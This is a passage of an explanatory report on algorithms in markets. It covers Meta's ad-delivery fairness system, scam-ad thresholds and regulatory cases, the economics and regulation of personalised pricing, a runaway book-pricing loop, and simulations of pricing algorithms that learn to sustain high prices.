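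The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who sees the housing advertisement. The system compares each group's share of impressions in the two audiences:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

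If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, and 40% of the advertisement's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. To close the gap, a tenth of all impressions would have to move from women to men. Meta estimates race from surnames and addresses, a method lenders also use.

While an advertisement runs, the system repeatedly measures its variance and adjusts the advertiser's bids. In the earlier auction, advertisement B beat A for Maya's attention by $0.24 to $0.20. If A were a housing advertisement that had reached too few women, a 25% increase in its bid would raise its total to $0.25, and Maya would see it. The software that chooses whether to raise or lower the bid does not receive her sex or race. It uses a numerical summary of her as a user.

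The parties set targets for how many advertisements must stay within a given variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024, the latest period covered by the five reports the Justice Department had listed by January 2025.

| Requirement | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
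| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, though for race about one in seven of the larger advertisements still missed by more than 10%. Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, calculated the same percentages as Meta. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Guidehouse applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta supplied and bought no advertisements of its own to check them. Guidehouse also tested the calculation on invented data and estimated that small samples and missing postcodes could not have changed whether Meta met the targets.

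### Testing the remedy from outside

For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought 36 pairs of advertisements in North Carolina, for 24 hours and $20 apiece. Each pair consisted of the same advertisement with the VRS on and with it off. They switched the system on by labelling the advertisement as housing. Meta's rules forbid unlabelled housing advertisements, so they used other subjects, such as a hair product, golf and university courses.

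Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) worked by its own measure, reducing racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible audience, so they estimated its make-up from the average result with the VRS on. This makes the system look somewhat more effective but does not affect their finding on cost. With the VRS on, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person cost 12% more to reach. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement, which the researchers call levelling down.

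The researchers also found loopholes in the targets. The formula counts impressions, not people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has no variance. It also gives an advertisement with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. The 81% target for race lets Meta leave out 19% of advertisements. If Meta left out the largest ones, about 79% of impressions would fall outside the target, judging by a sample of political advertisements from 2024. The researchers do not show that Meta did this. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against it, since advertisements with over 1,000 impressions met the targets more often, but they do not show how often the very largest did.

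The definition of variance also limits what it can detect. If a landlord uploads a customer list that is 90% white, and 90% of the advertisement's impressions go to white people, the variance is zero.

Imana and colleagues propose splitting the advertising budget between groups. In their tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's VRS did, and it cost less. Corpus and Koenecke found that splitting the budget still costs substantially more than doing nothing, so some of the expense may be unavoidable. Meta, rather than the advertiser, could pay it.

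Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit advertisements, where the settlement set no targets, but the system had a much weaker effect on them. Black users' share of deliveries of the hair-product advertisement was 60–65% with the system off, 43–44% when the researchers labelled it as housing, and 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement. The test used one advertisement and three audiences, so it is suggestive rather than conclusive.

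European equality bodies have since taken up job advertising. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's delivery of job advertisements on Facebook discriminated by sex, and France's Défenseur des droits reached a similar conclusion later that year. Neither decision is legally binding.

In the US, court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023). The settlement binds Meta only during its term, so unless the parties extended it, Meta may now change the system or switch it off. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but a group that suspects skew would have to prove it without the regular reports.

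### Scam advertisements and the 95% threshold

To stop fraud, the platform has to decide whether to accept an advertiser at all. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta trouble?*, Reuters reported in late 2025, from internal documents, that Meta blocked an advertiser it suspected of scams only if its algorithms calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud.

Under the threshold formula for card payments, a 95% threshold is right only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as keeping a fraudulent one, because 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95. The invented bank in the card example had a threshold of 4.8%, but it loses its own money when it approves a fraudulent payment. When a platform accepts a scam advertisement, its users lose the money and the platform collects a fee.

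Suppose a wrongful ban costs a platform 1,900 in lost business. Its best threshold then depends on whose losses it counts:

| Losses counted when a fraudster stays | Total | Threshold for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own, such as handling complaints | 100 | 95% |
| The same, plus 1,000 lost by users | 1,100 | 63% |
| The same, plus 5,000 lost by users | 5,100 | 27% |

If the fraudster also brought in 100 of advertising profit, that would cancel the platform's own loss, and the platform would never gain from a ban unless it counted its users' losses. These numbers are invented, and Meta may have chosen 95% for other reasons. A ban can ruin a small business that finds most of its customers on Facebook, which is a good reason to demand strong evidence.

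It is a weaker argument for doing nothing at 80%, because a platform could ask a suspected advertiser to prove its identity, much as card issuers ask for a passcode. Meta verifies some advertisers, but a later Reuters report found that it had resisted verifying all of them because it feared losing revenue (as relayed by SiliconANGLE, 2026).

In the same internal documents, Meta projected that 10% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling and banned products. The figure is a projection and covers more than scams, so it does not mean that fraudsters paid Meta $16 billion. Meta called allegations that it had failed to protect consumers baseless. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company fights fraud aggressively because users, legitimate advertisers and Meta itself do not want it.

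### The European and American cases

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Its investigators found that millions of scam advertisements had received billions of impressions in the EU. Meta had named scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, but the risk stayed largely the same, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook* (2026).

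The Commission says Meta did not properly examine a common tactic in which AI-generated or altered footage shows a public figure claiming to have got rich from an investment. It also accuses Meta of failing to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, make it easy to report many advertisements at once and exchange warning signs with banks. Banks could tell Meta which advertisers' customers later reported fraud, which a platform rarely learns on its own.

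The Commission's findings are preliminary. Meta, which rejects them, can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be more than $12 billion. A fine that large would change the sums in the table above, because Meta would then share in users' losses.

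On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam advertisements. The US Virgin Islands, the Consumer Federation of America and Santa Clara County in California had already brought similar cases. Rhode Island's complaint cites internal estimates that Meta showed users about 15 billion higher-risk scam advertisements a day, according to Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads*. The state wants penalties, compensation for consumers and Meta's allegedly unlawful profits. Meta calls the lawsuit unfounded and says the attorney general refused to discuss its work against scams.

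The state argues, under its law against deceptive trade practices, that Meta's public statements about fraud do not match how its advertising system operates. It also alleges that Meta "helped create and optimize these ads". Michael Yelnosky, a law professor quoted in Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia*, said this would make Meta more than a passive host, but that the state must support the claim with facts and a court must decide.

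### What each kind of watcher can find

Meta's own review operates on the largest scale. The company says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Because the 92% is a share of the advertisements Meta removed, it does not show what share of all scam advertisements Meta caught. That share would be 94% if Meta missed another 10 million and 14% if it missed another billion. The 159 million is also not comparable with the 15 billion a day, because the first figure counts advertisements and the second counts how often users saw them.

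User reports could reveal some of what Meta's software misses. Stone said in 2025 that users' reports of scams had halved in 18 months. There may have been fewer scams, but people may also have stopped reporting them, and the Commission considers Meta's reporting tools inadequate. Consumer groups in the European organisation BEUC found that Meta rejected nearly 43% of reports of illegal advertisements, according to Fakti.bg's *EC: Meta does not do enough to protect users from fraudulent ads*. Some rejections may have been correct. Even New York's attorney general was still receiving scam advertisements months after reporting such scams to Meta, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Leads Bipartisan Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Users* (2025). In that letter, 42 attorneys general asked Meta to have people review investment advertisements before they run,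 or to stop running them.

Public advertising libraries let outsiders search for scams that nobody has reported. Article 39 of the DSA requires very large platforms to publish each advertisement with the advertiser's name, who paid, the main targeting criteria and the number of people it reached, and to keep it available for a year after it last ran. A fraudster can give a false name if the platform does not verify it. Reuters also reported that Meta had adopted tactics that made scam advertisements much harder for regulators to find, so a platform may still carry scams even if a search finds none.

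An ad library is less useful for finding discrimination, because it doesn't have to include bids, predictions or the race of the audience. The DSA bans platforms from targeting ads by profiling people with sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion. But software can still skew an ad's audience by using clicks and prices instead.

Article 40 of the DSA gives approved researchers a right to request internal data for studies of systemic risks, and researchers can also seek access to public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too difficult, according to Philenews' *Facebook, Instagram και TikTok ξανά στο στόχαστρο της ΕΕ*. Two months later the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over shortcomings in its advertising library and in researchers' access to its data. With the right records, researchers could find out which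 part of the system causes skew, which paired tests don't show, but they would still need Meta's cooperation or a regulator willing to compel it.

Regulators can demand documents and impose penalties, but they are slow. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and took 31 months to reach a preliminary view. The Justice Department's settlement came almost four years after the original housing complaint.

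Journalists exposed both problems early, although they cannot force companies to release information. ProPublica reported on discriminatory advertising two years before the housing department's complaint, and the lawsuits by Rhode Island and the US Virgin Islands both cite Reuters' reporting on Meta's internal documents. Reporting on internal documents depends on somebody leaking them. If the lawsuits go ahead, the governments can ask the courts to order Meta to produce the records behind the 95% threshold, including records of how many suspected advertisers it kept and how many of those later proved to be frauds.

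## How does software set a price, and when does the price depend on the buyer?

Pricing software estimates how many units a seller would sell at each price, then picks the price that best serves the seller's goal, usually profit.

### From past sales to a price

The software first needs an estimate of how buyers respond to a price change. Economists measure this with price elasticity, roughly the percentage of sales a seller loses by raising the price 1%.

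Suppose an online shop picks half its visitors at random and offers them a lamp for 15, while the other half see a price of 16. It sells 1,000 lamps at 15 and 824 at 16. The elasticity is

e = −ln(824 / 1,000) / ln(16 / 15) ≈ 3

Random selection is important because sales depend on more than price. A shop that charged more for heaters in January, when more people need them, might find by comparing months that it sold more at the higher price. Software that relied on those records would wrongly predict that raising the price increases sales.

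The next step is to choose the price. Let p be the price, c the cost of one unit and k the size of the market. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the shop sells k × p^(−e) units, and its profit is

(p − c) × k × p^(−e)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = e × (p − c), and therefore

p = c × e / (e − 1)

With a cost of 10, the best price is 15 for buyers with an elasticity of 3 and 20 for buyers with an elasticity of 2. The best price depends only on the cost and on how readily buyers leave as the price rises, not on the size of the market. The formula works only for elasticities above 1. Below that, every price rise increases profit, so the software would keep raising the price unless someone set a limit.

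One test rarely determines the best price precisely. In the lamp example, the standard error of the elasticity is about 0.73, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 4.4, and the best price could be from about 13 to 27. The seller can narrow the range by testing more prices on more visitors. It also has to repeat the tests, because rivals' prices and buyers' tastes change.

If the software estimated the elasticity at 2 when it was really 3, it would charge 20 instead of 15. Buyers would pay a third more, and the seller would lose about 16% of its profit on lamps. Sellers therefore have a financial reason to look for this error. They can do so more cheaply than lenders can, because they only have to show some visitors a different price.

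### Same moment, different price

Dynamic pricing changes a price with market conditions such as demand, stock or time, while personalised pricing sets a price using data about the individual buyer. The pricing formula can show which of the two a seller is using.

Suppose a room costs a hotel 10 on a quiet night. When the hotel is nearly full, selling a room also means turning away a later guest, which raises the effective cost to 15. With an elasticity of 3, dynamic pricing raises the price from 15 to 22.50 for everyone who looks that evening. With personalised pricing, the hotel could charge one guest 15 and another 20 at the same moment, with the cost still at 10, because it believes the second is less likely to look elsewhere.

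The next table shows the lamp example again, assuming each group would buy 100 lamps at a price of 20. A shop that has to charge everyone the same price would make the most profit at 16.46. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they did pay.

| | One price | Separate prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price for buyers with elasticity 3 | 16.46 | 15 |
| Price for buyers with elasticity 2 | 16.46 | 20 |
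| Lamps bought, elasticity 3 | 179 | 237 |
| Lamps bought, elasticity 2 | 148 | 100 |
| Consumer surplus, elasticity 3 | 1,477 | 1,778 |
| Consumer surplus, elasticity 2 | 2,431 | 2,000 |
| Seller's profit | 2,113 | 2,185 |

The price-sensitive buyers gain about 300 and the others lose about 430, so buyers as a whole are worse off. The seller gains a little over 70. With other numbers, buyers as a whole could gain, particularly if the single price was so high that one group bought almost nothing.

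Dynamic pricing is generally lawful in the US, according to Mondaq (2026), a publisher of legal commentary, while nearly all the new laws and inquiries concern personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing. The two practices are easy to distinguish in theory but harder to tell apart in practice, because many kinds of data are used for both.

Location is the clearest example. A ride-hailing company needs the pick-up point to calculate the distance and count the drivers nearby, which affect the price for everyone on the street. The same coordinates can reveal that a customer is standing outside a hospital. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives a similar example in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), where a retailer's website charges a shopper more because they are already in one of the retailer's shops or car parks.

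Data from a phone raise the same difficulty. Some companies build profiles from device type, battery life and mouse clicks, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Continues Investigation into Surveillance Pricing Practices* (2026). A seller might use the device type to fit a page to the screen or to guess the owner's income.

Loyalty schemes present a personal price as a discount. A shop could list the lamp at 20 for everybody and send a coupon for 5 to the customers it considers price-sensitive. Customers would then pay the same prices as in the right-hand column of the table, even though the shop lists only one price.

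A price may depend on the buyer if another person making the same request at the same time and place would get a different price. Market conditions cannot explain such a difference. It could come from personal data or from chance, since sellers also vary prices at random to estimate demand.

### The $23 million book about flies

Some software sets a price at a fixed percentage of a rival's, without estimating demand. In April 2011 two sellers' rules of this kind pushed the price of an out-of-print biology book on Amazon, Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, above $23 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out how this happened after a researcher in his laboratory went to buy a copy and found 15 used ones, starting at $35.54, and two new ones for more than a million dollars each (Eisen 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

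Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen thought profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. He guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anybody ordered one, so it needed a margin.

Each round multiplied the prices by

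0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is a rise of almost 27%. The first row of the table gives the prices that Eisen's laboratory found, with bordeebook's taken from Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. The other rows apply the two multipliers in turn.

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
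| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |
| 3 | $3,530,663 | $4,486,021 |
| 4 | $4,478,395 | $5,690,200 |
| 5 | $5,680,526 | $7,217,614 |
| 6 | $7,205,344 | $9,155,031 |
| 7 | $9,139,467 | $11,612,507 |
| 8 | $11,592,766 | $14,729,640 |
| 9 | $14,704,600 | $18,683,503 |
| 10 | $18,651,741 | $23,698,697 |

The last figure is about $41 above the real peak of $23,698,655.93, which bordeebook reached on 18 April. The second-round price of $3,536,675 matches one that Eisen recorded.

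The price doubled about every three days. If bordeebook had started at $135, it would have needed about 41 rounds to reach $2.2 million, so the loop could have run for six weeks before Eisen's laboratory saw it. On 19 April profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. Four days later the price was back up to $237.19 (Anderson, 2011, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*).

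Either rule would have worked well enough against a seller who set prices by hand. Together they formed a feedback loop in which prices rise whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. If bordeebook had set its price only 0.1% above profnath's, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have slowly fallen. A maximum price of $200 in either seller's software would also have stopped the rise without anyone having to monitor the prices.

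The error in the book's price was easy to detect because the price was absurd and anyone could see it. A loop that settled at 20% above a sensible price might have run undetected for years.

### What experiments say about profit and buyers

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) reports the best-known field experiment on personalised pricing, run at ZipRecruiter, a US website where employers pay to advertise jobs. Dubé and Misra offered new customers randomly chosen monthly prices from $19 to $399 instead of the usual $99. They used the results and customers' registration details to predict how each type of customer would respond to price, then tested personalised prices on new customers.

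Most of the extra profit came from charging everybody more. The best single price raised expected profit by 55% over the $99 price. Personalised prices raised it by a further 19%, for a total gain of 86% (figures are rounded). Over 60% of customers would have paid less under personalised prices than under the best single price, but customers' total surplus fell because those who paid more lost more than the others gained.

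The 60% figure is relative to the best single price, which was far above the $99 charged before the experiment. A customer counted as better off could therefore still have paid more than before. The customers were also businesses buying a subscription, and households buying food may respond quite differently.

Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, studied a ride-hailing platform on which drivers bid for each trip and passengers choose between fares and waiting times. They used passengers' repeated choices to estimate how much each valued their time, then simulated personalised fares. In the simulation, passengers' surplus fell by 2.5%, while the total surplus of passengers, drivers and the platform rose by 5.2%. The platform could have earned much of the same extra profit by using the drivers' bids instead of the passengers' data, and passengers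 would have gained too. Because these results come from a simulation, they do not show that any passenger paid a personalised fare.

Binns and colleagues (2025) at Oxford studied fares for about 1.5 million Uber trips in Britain, using data that 258 drivers had obtained from the company. They found that after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers earned less per hour and Uber kept a larger share of what passengers paid. The data don't show whether two passengers who requested the same trip at the same moment would have paid the same fare.

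Competition can change these results. The FTC cites research by Rhodes and Zhou (2024), who found that buyers can be worse off when only some firms in a market personalise prices than when all or none do. A law could create that situation if it left large platforms free to personalise prices while small rivals lacked the data to do so.

### Do poorer buyers pay less?

The main argument for personalised pricing is that it can lower prices for people with less money. If poorer buyers are more sensitive to price, they are like the group in the lamp example that pays 15 instead of 16.46 and buys 58 more lamps. Universities and cinemas have long offered student discounts for much the same reason.

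But elasticity depends on a buyer's alternatives as well as their income. Someone on a low wage who has no car and lives near one shop may have to accept its price, while a wealthier person can drive to three others. Software that maximises profit would charge the first person more. In the FTC's examples of such buyers, a food delivery company quotes more to people who are unlikely to leave home, and a grocery chain charges a family more for milk because its data show several children in the household.

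Pandey and Caliskan (2021) analysed about 100 million ride-hailing trips in Chicago and found higher fares in neighbourhoods with more poverty and larger non-white populations. They compared neighbourhoods, not individual passengers, so the pattern could come from ordinary dynamic pricing where few drivers were available. Still, the study shows that poorer people can pay more even if the software has no personal data about them.

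Whether personalised pricing helps poorer buyers therefore depends on the market, and a seller with good data could find out for its own customers. The FTC asks for some of this information in its latest orders to companies.

### The Instacart tests

In September 2025, the non-profit groups Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers in four US cities shop for the same groceries on Instacart, a delivery app, from the same shops at the same time. In the results, published that December, about three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and some had as many as five. The highest price for an item was on average 13% above the lowest, and up to 23% above it.

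Because the volunteers shopped in the same shop at the same time, scarcity could not explain why some paid more than others. The volunteers' tests did not show what caused the difference, though. Instacart said the prices came from randomised tests that did not use personal data, and it ended those tests later in December.

Instacart's explanation fits the evidence, because random price tests would produce this pattern, though some customers still paid more. The tests also measure how customers respond to price, which is the first thing a seller would need to know if it later wanted to personalise prices.

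Other companies have denied basing prices on personal data. Delta Air Lines told US senators in 2025 that it had never used, was not testing and did not plan to use fares based on customers' personal information. Revionics, which sells pricing software to retailers, told the Associated Press that it does not recommend prices for specific individuals or use individual consumer data "in any manner" (Grantham-Philips, *FTC orders 8 companies to provide information on 'surveillance pricing' practices*, 2024). It said its software uses market-level factors such as past sales.

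A statement like Revionics's covers only its own product, and a retailer could still combine the recommended price with coupons based on a customer's history. Outsiders cannot confirm or refute any of these denials from the prices alone.

### How to show that a price was personal

To test whether a price depends on the buyer, an outsider has to compare sales that differ only in the buyer: the same item, quantity, seller, shop, moment, delivery address and delivery time slot. The comparison should use the final price, including fees and coupons, because a seller can vary those instead of the listed price.

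The tester then needs to work out whether price differences come from personal data or from chance. One way is to use several accounts with identical histories alongside accounts that differ in one feature, such as the type of phone. If the identical accounts get different prices, the seller is probably randomising. If average prices also differ consistently between iPhones and cheap Android phones in repeated tests, the seller is probably using the phone type or something closely linked to it.

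Random price tests can make such a difference hard to detect. Suppose a shop shows each buyer $4.00 or $4.50 at random but adds 10 cents for owners of expensive phones. If a tester uses ten accounts with expensive phones and ten without, the standard error of the difference in average price is about 11 cents, so the tester would probably miss the 10-cent difference. With 200 accounts of each type, the standard error falls to 2.5 cents, and the difference is easy to detect.

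Another weakness of new test accounts is that they have no history. A seller that sets prices from years of purchases might give them all the standard price. Real customers have histories, but they differ in so many ways that a tester can seldom tell which difference affected the price. To be certain, an investigator would need the seller's own records and software, as with advertising auctions.

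A single case is weak evidence that a price depended on the buyer. According to Mondaq, witnesses at a Senate hearing in August 2026 cited a reported 230% rise in the fare for someone booking funeral travel. The airline may have exploited the customer's situation, or the cheap seats may have sold out between two searches. Someone else would have had to search for the same seats at the same time to show which explanation was right.

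Ordinary buyers cannot run such tests every time they shop. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to the FTC in September 2026 that when prices already change rapidly, consumers struggle to know whether a price reflects supply and demand or their own data.

### Tell the buyer, or ban the practice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires most sellers that set a price with an algorithm and a customer's personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The month before, a federal judge had rejected a free-speech challenge from the National Retail Federation, a trade group. The law exempts location data when a ride-hailing company uses it only to calculate a fare from distance and time.

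Three states had gone further by early August 2026 and banned surveillance pricing for groceries. Mondaq lists them as Maryland, Connecticut and, from 23 July, New Jersey, and counts more than 40 other bills on the subject in over two dozen states. New Jersey's law forbids food shops and delivery platforms from setting individual prices with data such as browsing, real-time location, purchase history or inferred demographic characteristics, according to another Mondaq article (2026). The law also restricts electronic shelf labels, which let a shop change its displayed prices remotely.

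New Jersey allows loyalty discounts if the shop meets detailed rules on disclosure and consent. Banning them would almost certainly have angered the shoppers who use them, but the exemption matters because a coupon can have the same effect as a personal price. Its impact will depend largely on whether shops have to offer every member the same discount.

The FTC says it lacks the power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. In August 2026 it instead proposed a policy on when it would treat undisclosed personalised pricing as deceptive or unfair. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0 and took comments until 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026).

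A practice is deceptive under the FTC's existing test if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their decision. The FTC argues that someone who sees a price on a shop's website normally expects other shoppers to see the same one. A buyer who knew that others might see a different price could compare shops, open a private browsing window or decide not to buy.

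Under the unfairness test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The FTC considers a higher price a possible injury and argues that people cannot avoid one they don't know about. It also points out that any benefits of personalised pricing would remain if sellers disclosed the practice. It takes no position on whether a fully disclosed personal price could still be unfair.

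Under the proposal, a seller should disclose that the price is personal, the basis for it and the types of data behind it. This is much more than the sentence New York requires. The FTC says that telling customers only that a price is "specially selected" would probably mislead them. An adequate notice might explain that the price reflects the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on past purchases from the same shop through the same account. The customer could then log out and check the price again.

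The policy has a weakness, because the duty depends on what buyers expect. The FTC already accepts that prices for insurance and credit vary with the individual, since they reflect risk. If personalised pricing became common in groceries, shoppers might stop expecting a uniform price, and sellers could argue that they no longer had a false expectation to correct. The policy would also not be binding, so in any lawsuit the FTC would still have to prove a breach of an existing law.

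Since May 2022, the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, as amended in 2019, has required traders selling online or by phone to tell buyers before the sale if they personalised the price through automated decision-making. This duty applies regardless of what the buyer expected. It does not cover dynamic pricing that only follows market demand.

| Rule | Sales covered | What the seller must do |
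|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Mostly online and phone sales | Say that it personalised the price |
| New York's act | Most consumer sales, with exemptions | Display a fixed sentence |
| FTC proposal | Sales where buyers expect a uniform price | Disclose the personalisation, its basis and the types of data |
| New Jersey's ban | Groceries | Not set individual prices from consumer data, apart from permitted loyalty discounts |

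The EU's rule is binding, but a customer who is told that a price is personal still does not learn whether it is higher or lower than other people's, or which data to correct. Under the FTC's version, the customer would learn which data was used but not how the price compares. None of the three disclosure rules requires a seller to state the price it would have charged a customer it knew nothing about, which is probably the figure customers would most like to see.

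A ban on personalized prices would spare shoppers from reading notices about them, but some would miss out on lower prices. That loss seems easier to accept for groceries, which people must buy even if they have no other store to choose from, than for job advertisements sold to businesses.

### The FTC's orders to nine companies

On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices: the airlines Delta, United and JetBlue, the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, the delivery companies DoorDash and Instacart, and the retailers Walmart and Target. The orders are part of a market study and are not a finding that any of the companies broke the law, as James (2026) notes in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*.

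In July 2024 the FTC began a study of surveillance pricing by sending orders to eight firms that sold pricing tools and services, including Revionics and Mastercard. According to Mondaq, the resulting report, in January 2025, confirmed that the practice was widespread. The FTC's proposal of August 2026 says that its extent is not well understood, and the agency now complains that it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the suppliers. The newer view is more convincing, because a supplier can describe what its software can do, but only the shop knows what it charged.

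The companies have 45 days from receiving the orders to reply, and most questions cover the period since January 2023. According to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026), the orders list 24 categories of personal information, including location, family status and how a customer reacted to earlier prices. Under the orders, the price includes coupons, promotions and loyalty offers, so a company could not report only its list prices and leave out personal discounts.

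The FTC also wants to know whether each method raises or lowers prices and when employees change or override the software's results, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes how companies use personal data to set prices* (2026). The answers could show how often anyone at these companies reviews an automated price. The same orders cover pay for drivers and couriers. Software may use a worker's record of accepting offers to estimate the lowest pay they would accept.

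Private plaintiffs are trying to obtain similar records. National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* (2026) lists a proposed class action, *Phillips v. JetBlue Airways Corporation*, among the lawsuits over the use of personal or browsing data in pricing or pay. A company that receives an FTC order can ask the agency to narrow or cancel it, and the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it.

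## Can pricing algorithms keep prices high without an agreement?

The two booksellers' pricing rules raised a price by accident, and the price collapsed once people noticed. If two sellers' software raised prices by 20% and held them there, the sellers would profit, and regulators would struggle to stop them under competition law unless the sellers had agreed to do it.

### Why the law depends on an agreement

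The main US law against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts have long read this as requiring an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel pricing software, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit described an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". If two hotel managers agree over lunch to charge $200 a night, they break the law even if one of them later charges $190. If each sees the other's rate online and independently decides to match it, they don't break this law, even though guests pay just as much.

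The law tolerates matching rivals' prices partly because a ban would be hard to obey and enforce. A petrol station would have to set its price while ignoring the price posted across the road, and a judge would have to say what it should have charged. Courts therefore want additional evidence, which lawyers call plus factors, beyond parallel prices. Examples are a motive to conspire, conduct that makes sense for a seller only if its rivals cooperate, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of private data.

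This gap was tolerable while sellers found it hard to keep prices high without talking to each other. Each had to guess whether a rival's price cut was a clearance sale or the start of a price war. Software can check rivals' prices all day and respond at once, which removes much of the guesswork. Independent programs might keep prices high by learning to retaliate against price cuts, or rivals might do so by following the advice of one vendor that holds all their private data.

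### Programs that learn to retaliate

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated the first possibility. In their basic market, two sellers with the same costs repeatedly set prices at the same time and see the results after each round. Buyers choose one of the two products or buy nothing, and the cheaper product attracts more buyers, but not all of them. The table gives each seller's profit per 1,000 potential buyers, calculated from the simulation's demand formula with a unit cost of 1.

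| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each does the best it can against the other | 1.47 | 1.47 | 223 | 223 |
| Both charge what a monopolist would | 1.92 | 1.92 | 337 | 337 |
| A undercuts B for one round | 1.66 | 1.92 | 412 | 201 |

If both prices are high, A gains 75 by undercutting B once. If B responds by competing, each seller's profit falls to 223, and A loses 114 in each round this lasts, compared with keeping prices high. One round of retaliation wipes out the gain, so a seller that expects retaliation and cares about later rounds does better by keeping its price high.

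Nobody told the programs this. Each used Q-learning, a method of trial and error that keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. The table has a row for every pair of prices the sellers might have charged in the previous round and a column for every price the program could charge next. With 15 possible prices, it has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. After each round the program updates the entry it has just used:

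new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α is how fast the program learns and δ is how much weight it gives to future profit. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 6, the round's profit is 0.3 and the best estimate in the next row is 6.2. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6.2), or about 6.03. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks a price at random, which it does less often as time passes.

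The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level without communicating. Their profits typically exceeded the competitive level by 70–90% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit. In the table above, that would be a profit of about 303 to 326 for each seller, or 36–46% more than under competition.

The researchers tested whether the programs had learned to retaliate, because prices might also have been high if the programs had failed to find the competitive price. They took pairs of programs whose prices had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and then let both carry on. The other program cut its price in the next round. Both then raised their prices step by step, returning to the original level after about half a dozen rounds. If the other program had merely failed to learn, its rival could have kept undercutting it at a profit.

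### How far does the simulation carry over to real markets?

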